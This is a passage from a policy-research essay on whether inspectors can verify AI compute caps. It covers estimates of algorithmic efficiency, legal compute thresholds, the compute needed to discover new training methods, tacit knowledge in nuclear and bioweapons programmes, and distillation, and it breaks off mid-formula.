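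More important for a verifier, the estimates measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to repeat what somebody has already done. Unlike a lab at the frontier, a lab that is catching up knows that its goal is reachable and can learn from the model that got there first. MIRI's rates therefore belong in the columns of the table above about matching an old model. They don't show that a lab at the cap would gain 3,600-fold in effective compute, because a method that copies a strong model with little compute may not help a lab surpass it.

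One of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate acknowledges in an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter that these estimates are shaky. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so every estimate rests on few models. At least one estimate also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date, which is false, and a critic has argued that correcting this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. The researcher's own guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, and he adds that it might change from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4-fold a year. Amodei has seen a frontier lab's internal results, but he gave no derivation for his figure.

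All the historical rates also come from years when training runs were growing fast. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important methods save more compute in larger runs, so efficiency might grow more slowly under a fixed cap than it did in those years.

For planning, a range of 3-fold to 10-fold a year seems reasonable at the frontier, and about 20-fold for catching up, but both estimates are quite uncertain. A verifier who treated any single number as known would be making a bigger assumption than any made in inspecting the chips.

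### "Algorithmic" progress includes better data

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that they usually take it to be the rise in capability that extra training compute doesn't account for, much as economists estimate productivity growth from output that extra labour and capital don't account for. The estimate therefore includes anything besides compute that raises scores, including cleaner training text and practice for the tests as well as new model designs.

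A comparison in the Epoch AI essay suggests that data accounts for a large part of the efficiency gains. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but their designs are recognisably related, and it's hard to see how the differences between them could explain a gain that large. Over the same years, labs moved from raw web text to filtered, rewritten and machine-generated text aimed at the skills they wanted, and spending on data rose into the billions of dollars.

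Even so, the essay's author isn't sure the estimates support this argument. Some of them try to exclude machine-generated data and still find fast progress. Ho and colleagues also could not separate better data from better use of data in their 2024 model.

The mixture complicates verification. If a lab doubles its efficiency by buying a better dataset, an inspector could ask to see the invoice, but if the gain comes from a better rule for filtering web pages, there may be only a few lines of code to find. Neither improvement changes the number of operations in the training run.

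### How closely compute tracks capability

The evidence so far covers industry averages, but an inspector examining one run at one lab would want to know how far a single model can be from the average.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into the effects of training compute, release date and developer, plus a remainder specific to each model. Compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but only 32% of the variation across all models.

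After allowing for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was still 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th percentile. In the statistical fit, that is the difference between a score of about 35% and one of about 65%. An inspector could therefore know which lab trained a model, when, and with how many operations, and still not know which of those scores to expect.

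Compute was bound to explain most of the improvement at the frontier, because the compute behind the top model rose almost 5,000-fold over the period studied. This makes the frontier result less encouraging for compute monitoring than it looks. Under a cap, compute would stop varying among the leading labs, and the differences between them would come from factors the inspector can't count. The researchers also relied on outside guesses for the compute of many proprietary models, and they left out reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer. When they added ten of them back, compute mattered somewhat less at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor.

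DeepSeek-V3 reached the frontier of its time with about one eleventh of the chip-hours used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Its final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, while Llama took about 30.84 million hours on more powerful H100s (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Josephson credits DeepSeek's more memory-efficient design, lower-precision arithmetic for some steps, and a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each token.

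The lab in the earlier example, with 20,000 chips and a 90-day record, has 43 million chip-hours available. If its chips were comparable to those used in each case, that would be enough for one training run like Llama's, with some time left over, or about 15 like DeepSeek's. A verifier who saw only the total could not tell whether the lab's runs were more like Llama's or DeepSeek's.

The comparison probably overstates the usual gap. Llama 3.1 405B has a reputation for relying on extra compute instead of better methods, and DeepSeek's model came out some months later. The hours also cover only the final runs, not the experiments that led to them. But an agreement has to work for the most efficient lab as well as the typical one.

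### Compute that a training total misses

Even a correct count of training operations can be the wrong measure of what a model can do. According to a joint article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Labs now improve models in several other ways. Standard compute totals give some of these the wrong weight and omit others.

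Post-training is the clearest case where a simple sum of compute gives operations the wrong weight, because it counts an operation in post-training the same as one in pretraining. OpenAI probably built its reasoning model o1 from GPT-4o, using additional compute that was likely less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult competition mathematics. The article estimates that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing.

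Other work happens outside the run that produces the model:

- **Synthetic data.** A model writes text or exercises for another model to train on. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this material took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, and a stronger model, GPT-4o, did the writing.
- **Reward models.** During reinforcement learning, a separate model often grades the answers. Labs may have to generate and score millions of responses to train it. OpenAI researchers credited a strong grader for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.
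- **Computation at answering time.** A reasoning model can do better on a hard question by working on it for longer, and any model can do more with a web browser or a coding environment. This adds nothing to the training total, because training is over.

A verifier who monitors all of a lab's declared chips is better placed than a regulator who asks for one number per model, because the logs would at least record the grading runs and data generation as jobs. The verifier would still have to decide which model each job contributed to and how much it helped, which Epoch AI and its co-authors think researchers understand poorly even with full information. If a lab buys its synthetic data, or generates it by querying another company's model, the operations happen on someone else's chips.

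Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Until about September 2024, labs typically spent 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. New reasoning techniques then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, $2 million of the new post-training on top of $20 million of pretraining could match a model that had cost $200 million to pretrain.

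Ranking the two models by the compute used in their training runs would have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI's total compute would have correctly suggested progress, because the company's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also thinks GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than the other model, once experiments are included. These are outside estimates, based partly on press reports. They suggest that a lab's total research compute is a better guide to its progress than the size of its largest training run, although it is less informative about any particular model.

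### The dispute over legal thresholds

Lawmakers have still had to choose a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act also use a 10^26 threshold.

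Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of using compute to decide which models need regulatory scrutiny. They argue that a developer can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before training begins, so a regulator can learn of a model before anyone uses it. Cloud providers can check the figure without learning how the model works. Because models that use more compute cost more to train, a threshold also spares small developers the paperwork. Evading the threshold by using less compute is partly self-defeating, since with a given method it produces a weaker model.

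They want to use training compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer study. Capability tests would then determine what precautions a developer must take. Sastry and colleagues see the same use for training compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor stand-in for risk and that fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the thresholds' limited purpose. The later article from Epoch AI and its co-authors makes Hooker's objection more precise. Regulators could account for better pretraining by revising the threshold from time to time, but that wouldn't correct a compute count that leaves out a growing share of what makes models capable.

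The two sides agree more than this suggests. The Epoch AI article accepts that the most capable models will probably keep coming from the developers that use the most compute, and that a threshold could still show which ones deserve scrutiny. They still disagree about whether a threshold will keep catching the right models. It can work even when compute ranks two models in the wrong order, as in the GPT-5 case, provided both are above the threshold, but it fails if a dangerous model falls below it and nobody examines that model.

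The critics now have the stronger case against counting only pretraining compute. Heim and Koessler recommended doing so because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total and developers repeat it many times. That was sensible in 2024, but by 2025 compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, fast enough that it could soon exceed pretraining compute. A recital, or explanatory passage, in the EU's AI Act suggests counting compute for fine-tuning and synthetic data too. California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

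It is harder to decide where to move the threshold. Better methods are a reason to lower it, since they reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year. But a lower threshold would cover more small developers and harmless models, and Heim and Koessler note that regulators may want to raise it if models above it turn out to be safe. Developers will also look for ways to stay just below it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines several such loopholes and still favours thresholds, because they are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify models before they cause harm.

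These arguments support using compute as a filter inside a country, where a regulator can follow up by demanding access to the model. A treaty that caps training runs relies more heavily on the compute measurement. If rivals agree only to a limit of 10^26 FLOP, they have no second check to catch a model that is more capable than its compute suggests.

### What a compute reading supports

A verified compute figure becomes useful when the verifier can calibrate it against a model that has already been tested. Suppose inspectors have thoroughly tested one of a lab's models and know that training it took 10^26 FLOP. Three months later, the lab declares another run of the same size. If efficiency grows 2-fold to 50-fold a year, the interval from the Epoch AI essay, it grows by a factor of 1.2 to 2.7 in three months. The inspectors can reasonably expect the new model to be somewhat better, but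 not vastly better.

If two years pass without another test, the same rates give a factor of 4 to 2,500. The inspectors still have the same verified reading of 10^26 FLOP, but they can no longer infer much about the model from it.

Even the three-month forecast is only a rough range. It assumes that the lab improves at about the industry's pace, but the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found was between models from the same developers. A lab could also make a sudden advance, as OpenAI did with reasoning training, and the compute record wouldn't reliably show it. A large reading doesn't guarantee a strong model either, since a lab can waste compute. A verifier can't turn the reading into a ceiling on capability without knowing the lab's efficiency, which depends on the know-how the verifier was hoping to infer.

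## How much compute it takes to discover better methods

A verifier who can't infer a lab's know-how from its total compute might still detect when the lab is gaining more, because AI researchers learn largely by running experiments on chips. If every worthwhile experiment took thousands of chips, an inspector who monitored large clusters would also see the research, and a cap on compute would slow research as well as training. If a handful of chips is enough, much of the research will go unnoticed.

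### What 36 innovations cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 improvements to pretraining. Barnett took the improvements from Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they build on, because both were leading open models whose developers had described the training in detail. He excluded improvements that none of these models used, however often other researchers had cited them.

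For each improvement, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total compute for all the models the researchers trained. He also recorded the speed of their hardware. The Transformer's inventors, for instance, trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips and used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do that much computation in a little more than a day.

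| Innovation | What it does | Total operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The basic design of current language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| PTD-P (2021) | Splits the training of one model across many chips | Negligible | 480 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the step in which a model relates tokens to each other | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Divide compute between model size and data | 1.1 × 10^23 | Not reported |
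| FP8-LM (2023) | Trains with less precise, cheaper arithmetic | 1.1 × 10^23 | 16 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.9 × 10^23 | Not reported |

Discovering a method can take few operations but many chips, as it did for PTD-P. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to discover. Most of these perform the same calculations faster or spread them over more chips, so researchers could test them with a brief run, sometimes on hundreds of chips, without training a whole model to check that the results were as good. A monitor that takes a snapshot of each chip every ten days would probably miss such a test.

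Half of the innovations took no more than 10^21 FLOP. In Barnett's simulations, limiting researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to hardware equal to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the 36. He thinks even this overstates the effect, because researchers under a cap would use less compute or run their chips for longer. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

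But the compute used to discover new methods is rising. Among innovations that took a meaningful number of operations, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold a year. The computing power a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. Of the eight innovations from 2024, none is among the 18 that took the least compute, and seven took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow research. But researchers with large clusters may run large experiments simply because they can, so the trend doesn't show how much compute they would need if it were scarce.

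### What the list leaves out

Barnett counted only experiments that researchers reported in the paper introducing a successful idea. If nineteen ideas fail for each one that works, and all take the same compute to test, an innovation that appears to take 10^21 FLOP actually takes 2 × 10^22. That would still occupy only 20 H100s for a month, or 0.1% of the chips at a lab with 20,000, so including failed ideas doesn't make compute monitoring effective.

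The finding about eight H100s is weaker than the one about operations. Only 23 of the innovations have a hardware figure, and none of the 2024 innovations does, so the finding mainly describes older work. The list also omits all post-training innovations and whatever companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have kept secret. Barnett guessed that post-training experiments needed less compute than pretraining ones, but warned that this could change as labs spent more on reinforcement learning.

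The list also gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor speed-up. If the few innovations that matter most need large clusters, a cap that rules out half the list could block nearly all the progress.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested which innovations mattered most. They changed the components of a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and a group that together should have cut compute 21.7-fold cut it only 7.9-fold.

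They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, across a range of sizes. A Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that the early Transformer's advantage had grown to 352-fold for the training runs of 2023. The Chinchilla scaling laws added another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they reconstruct.

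If they are right, a compute cap limits algorithmic progress more than Barnett's count suggests. A method like the Transformer is worth less to a lab that can only train small models, and the lab may not notice the method's value. Some methods might even do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones, and a lab without a large cluster would probably discard them.

The 352-fold figure is uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights. When the researchers varied the measured difference in scaling by 25%, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gains, but they acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might have scaled better. In 2024, Ho and colleagues looked for such scale-dependent progress in published results and found almost none. However, they fitted a formula to hundreds of dissimilar models, whereas Gundlach's team trained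 the competing designs side by side, which gives better evidence, at least for the Transformer.

### Discovery and validation

The Transformer is the most scale-dependent innovation in Gundlach's analysis, yet it is among those on Barnett's list that took the least compute to discover. A small team found it with eight chips, and its advantage grew as others trained larger models. Discovering an idea that might work can therefore take far less compute than confirming that it works at the model size that matters.

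Discovering the Chinchilla scaling laws, by contrast, took a series of fairly large experiments. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had published a rule for dividing compute between model size and data, but it was wrong, partly because their models were too small. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, which corrected the rule, used over 2,000 times as much compute as the Transformer paper.

Small tests can also make a useful idea look pointless. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving method that researchers introduced in 2019 and tested mainly on small models. Those models had memory to spare, so the benefit wasn't obvious until models grew. The opposite mistake seems common too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google, who report that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly.

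Validation is therefore the more promising target for a verifier. Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. A lab that wants to know which of its 50 promising ideas will still work in a large model needs more chips, which makes it easier to detect.

But a lab could postpone validation by collecting ideas during an agreement and testing them after it ends, though until then it wouldn't know which ideas work. It could also try a new method in a training run that the agreement permits.

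### Can researchers replace experiments?

How much a cap on experiments slows a lab depends on whether its researchers can make up for missing compute by thinking harder. They might design better experiments, stop bad ones early, or learn more from small ones. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a common model, total research effort is

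*R* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where *K* is research compute, *L* is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, enough labour can replace compute. If it is below 1, adding researchers helps less and less, and the amount of compute sets a ceiling on effort.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A lab that can easily substitute compute for researchers should respond by buying much more compute per employee. The labs did so, and the resulting estimate, σ = 2.58, suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes.

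Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ under a different assumption, that researchers need experiments close in size to the lab's largest models. What matters in that case is how many such experiments the lab can afford. Each operation got cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Labs kept paying for these experiments, which suggests they had no alternative. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

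The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The researchers had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. Because the second version controls for training compute, this assumption leaves it with no independent variation in research compute, and its result depends entirely on headcount. Calculating compute prices a different way lowered the first version's estimate to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements.

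Tom Davidson had answered the argument about near-frontier experiments a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past decade. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. Researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a lab's compute. More efficient algorithms also let a lab run more experiments of a given size on the same chips.

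Davidson allows that compute could become a bottleneck. An estimate of σ = 0.7 from American manufacturing would imply that, with compute fixed, even unlimited labour could speed up AI research only about sixfold. He finds that implausibly low and thinks a ceiling above 30-fold is more likely. His reasons are mostly informal, including conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, researchers expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck, but thought AI labour could still make progress 2 to 20 times as fast.

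Josephson accepts Davidson's historical point but argues that a "small" experiment is now larger than it used to be. Leading labs now run experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which are tiny next to a flagship training run but large enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. It also explains why Josephson, unlike Barnett, expects export controls to slow, but not stop, the discovery of major new methods.

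Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. Until someone runs that experiment, a verifier shouldn't assume that a lab with half the research compute discovers better methods half as fast.

### When the researchers run on chips

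Human researchers can think about an experiment for a month without using an AI chip. Automated ones can't. Whitfill and Wu write total research labour as

*L* = *H* + *AK*_inf / *c*,

where *H* is human labour, *K*_inf is the compute that runs AI researchers, *c* is the compute that one of them initially needs, and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. The second term leaves a trace on monitored chips even when no experiment is running.

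If each AI system doing research occupies one H100, a thousand of them would use 5% of the chips at the lab with 20,000. That is far more than most of the experiments on Barnett's list would need. An inspector who knew what those chips were doing could roughly measure how much research the lab was attempting. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers as separate inputs, either of which could limit research. It lists how labs split their research spending as one of the biggest unknowns, so a reliable record of workloads would be useful well beyond verification.

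The trace is hard to interpret because running a model to do research looks much the same from outside as running it to answer customers, unless inspectors are allowed to examine what it reads and writes. The trace also shrinks as efficiency rises. If efficiency triples, the same work needs only a third of the chips. A lab could also move the work elsewhere, since AI systems are easy to copy. Scher expects AI systems to be considerably harder to detect than human researchers, particularly small models that run on consumer hardware.

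AI systems doing research may also need fewer experiments for each discovery, if they choose and design experiments better. The inspector would then see more chips running models and fewer running experiments, with no fixed ratio between the increase and the decrease.

### What a monitor could see, by size of experiment

The table sorts Barnett's innovations by total operations and assumes that H100s run at 40% of their top speed.

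| Size of experiment | H100s needed to finish in a month | Innovations on Barnett's list | What a monitor could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^21 FLOP | 1 or fewer | 18 | A job in the logs of declared chips; almost nothing elsewhere |
| 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP | 1 to 100 | 11 | A job in the logs; a hidden site would fit in a shipping container |
| 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | 100 to 10,000 | 7, all below 4 × 10^23 | Sampling of declared chips starts to work; larger hidden sites may show up from above |
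| Above 10^25 FLOP | More than 10,000 | None | Sampling works well; a hidden site would draw about 10 megawatts or more |

For an owner of 100,000 H100s, Shavit's estimates imply that a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^23 FLOP within a month requires about 76,000 chip inspections a year, 100 times as many as for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Discovering each of the 36 innovations took too little compute to be caught with few inspections, although confirming that one of them works in a flagship model may take enough.

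With complete logs of declared chips, a verifier could see much more, including the number and size of experiments and the total compute spent on them. The total is probably the most useful figure for a verifier who wants to limit how much a lab learns, because a lab could stay under a limit on the size of each experiment and still run a great many of them. With 1,000 H100s, a lab could repeat all the training in the original Transformer paper about 25,000 times in a month, using no more than 4 × 10^19 FLOP each time.

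## Knowledge held by people and knowledge taken from other labs

A complete log of a lab's experiments would not include its researchers' unwritten skill (tacit knowledge) or any methods the lab has picked up from others. Tacit knowledge is hard to inspect, but it may also spread slowly and fade without practice, which would make an agreement easier to keep. A lab can acquire know-how from a competitor quickly, and may need very little compute to absorb it.

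### Copying a laser

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists depend on tacit knowledge. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Most cyclists couldn't explain how they do it, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) examined what this meant for physicists trying to copy a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the TEA laser in early 1970. It cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff.

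Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that got a laser working had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a group that already had one. Even a visit often wasn't enough, because the builders didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British group found such precise machining impossibly difficult. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to a template, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

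Some scientists also withheld information by answering visitors' questions but volunteering nothing. One described this as telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A lab's staff could do the same when inspectors interview them.

Collins leaves open the possibility that written instructions could have been enough. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, though the American laboratory that tried to follow it still phoned the authors first. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) describes measurements of sapphire that other scientists could repeat only about 20 years after Russian researchers had made them. Collins suggests that slightly fuller reports would help in such cases. So part of what looks like tacit knowledge is ordinary information that people haven't written down yet, because they either didn't notice it or preferred to keep it to themselves.

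### Could people forget how to build the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argue that if design work stops and the last designers retire without training successors, anyone who wants the weapons again will partly have to reinvent them.

Some of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought the design would be easy once there was enough plutonium. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the study, the first plan for the laboratory provided for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on practical problems such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

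MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then, designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25% of it. A newcomer who had studied the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed.

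The Soviet programme comes close to a test of what documents can do without people. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. A Soviet physicist whom *Notes on Dark Sun* quotes remembered finding about 10,000 pages of reports, mostly American, in the safes of the department that handled atomic espionage. Copying the bomb nevertheless took the Soviet Union four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original, as Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

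Those four years don't measure how much the lack of skill slowed the Soviet project, because its engineers also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. The British case complicates the argument too, because Britain had both documents and several scientists who had worked on the American bomb, yet it took longer than the original project.

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their own argument. People who know that a bomb is possible won't give up after early failures. They could also learn relevant skills from civilian nuclear power or industrial work with explosives, and a crude weapon might take far less skill than a modern one. The loss MacKenzie and Spinardi imagine would follow a break of perhaps two generations, much longer than any pause AI companies are discussing.

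Research on biological weapons suggests that having skilled people isn't enough either. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) compared the former American and Soviet programmes with smaller ones, including that of the terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo, and found that success also depended on how a programme organised and managed its staff. Secrecy hindered programmes by restricting who could learn from whom. An AI lab that broke an agreement in secret might have the same difficulty, since its researchers couldn't recruit openly or discuss their work with colleagues elsewhere.

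*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses her later book, in which she observes that scientists usually adapt written protocols and rarely record the changes. It also contains a strong counterexample, the Soviet biological programme, which produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria despite rigid planning, secrecy and even faked results. A state with enough money and determination can apparently overcome a good deal of missing skill and bad management. Frontier AI labs are far more like such a programme than like a terrorist group, at least in their resources.

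### What copies easily in machine learning

Much of machine learning is easier for another lab to copy than a laser is. A lab can copy a formula or a change to the training code exactly, without machining any parts. It can also check its work quickly by training a small model and comparing the error with the published result. Google's researchers described the Transformer in a paper, and labs across the world built on it without anyone from Google visiting them.

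Other knowledge is probably more like the laser. Suppose the prediction error jumps on the 20th day of a training run on all of a lab's 20,000 chips. The cause could be a bad batch of data, a faulty chip, a setting that is too aggressive, or arithmetic that is too imprecise. An engineer who has seen similar failures may guess correctly within an hour. A team without that experience might have five candidate explanations, each taking two days to test on the full cluster. Testing all five would use 4.8 million chip-hours, more than DeepSeek reported for the whole final training run of V3.

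Choosing which ideas deserve a large test takes similar judgement. The lab's records may show which ideas the researcher chose without showing how the researcher chose them.

It is unclear how much of this skill is tacit. Nuclear weapons designers could run only a limited number of tests, and the explosion destroyed any sensor close to it. AI labs, by contrast, can record the errors, settings and hardware faults of a training run in as much detail as they like. They also have good commercial reasons to write down what went wrong, since the engineer who remembers may leave. With good records, a newcomer could learn from hundreds of past failures without having been there, although reading about them is probably a poor substitute for practice.

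Inspectors can't observe an engineer's judgement directly, but they may see some of its effects. If logs show a lab's large runs repeatedly failing and restarting, the lab is probably still learning how to manage them. Logs of smooth runs are less informative, because the lab may have skilled engineers or may have kept to a design that trains reliably.

### Whether a pause would erode skill

The United States voluntarily halted nuclear testing for three years from 1958. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that during the halt people relied more on computer programs and trusted the results more, especially as some senior staff left towards the end. American designers plainly didn't forget how to make weapons in those three years, but their confidence may have grown faster than their ability, which is a different risk.

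After nuclear testing ended in the 1990s, the weapons laboratories worked to preserve what they knew. Gusterson (2005) describes how they trained new scientists through simulations and tried to interpret test data that had sat in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s. An AI lab that expects a pause to end would have good reason to do the same. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the materials and institutions that support the weapons.

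A two-year cap on the size of training runs would therefore probably not destroy much skill. Engineers would keep practising on runs at the limit and would get out of practice only with larger ones. A complete halt to large training runs could do more damage, particularly if the people who had managed the biggest runs moved to other work and new chips made their experience less relevant.

The lost skill would be hard to recover without anyone noticing. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it slows a programme down and gives others more time to detect it. If a lab can relearn how to manage huge training runs only by attempting them, it has to practise on the kind of job that inspectors are best at finding. Skill at small experiments would be easier to recover unnoticed, because a lab could practise on jobs that are harder to find.

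Skill also moves between organisations when people do. Governments tried to prevent staff from moving between nuclear weapons programmes, and most later programmes had very little direct help from experienced designers. AI researchers, by contrast, work in an ordinary job market. When one leaves for a competitor, the competitor gains skill that no document contains, and the original lab loses that skill only if nobody else there has it.

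### When the researcher is a model

Automation removes some of these limits. If an AI system learns to diagnose failed training runs as well as a lab's best engineer, the skill is stored mainly in the model's weights, and partly in its prompts and the software that gives it access to the cluster. The lab can then run a thousand copies without spending five years training anyone, and the skill won't fade during a pause as long as somebody keeps the files.

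The same change gives inspectors more to examine. They could read the system's prompts and the logs of its work, including the experiments it considered and rejected. They could also give a copy of the system a broken training run and see whether it finds the fault. Nobody can read the skill directly from the weights, but inspectors can repeat the same test on a copy, which keeps its skill, while a researcher may retire or forget. The lab might still show inspectors an older version, or withhold a prompt that makes the system much better.

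Some of a lab's tacit knowledge may not move into a model. In the 1990s, MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into artificially intelligent machines. That objection is strongest against machines that follow written rules, whereas today's models learn from examples. Collins later argued that much tacit knowledge belongs to a community, not to the individuals who draw on it, and that machines lack it (summarised in Taber 2013). On this view, a stolen copy of a lab's research system would lose something when used at another lab, such as shared habits or knowledge of which colleague to ask. The loss may be small if the original lab does much of its work in code, chat messages and documents that the system can read.

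Automation also creates new skills for people to learn. In a podcast summarized by George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley says that new technologies, including AI, don't remove the need for expertise in biological weapons work, because using them requires new expertise. Supervising thousands of AI researchers may be one such skill. If so, a lab could hand over all its weights and prompts and still keep an advantage because its staff use them better.

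### Distillation, step by step

A competitor can also acquire some of a model's skill without obtaining the weights. In distillation, a lab trains its own model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher:

1. The lab picks a skill, such as fixing faulty code, and writes thousands or millions of prompts that exercise it.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and collects the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them.
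3. It removes bad answers. For code, it can run tests and keep only what passes.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers.

For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, the fourth step adjusts the student's weights to reduce

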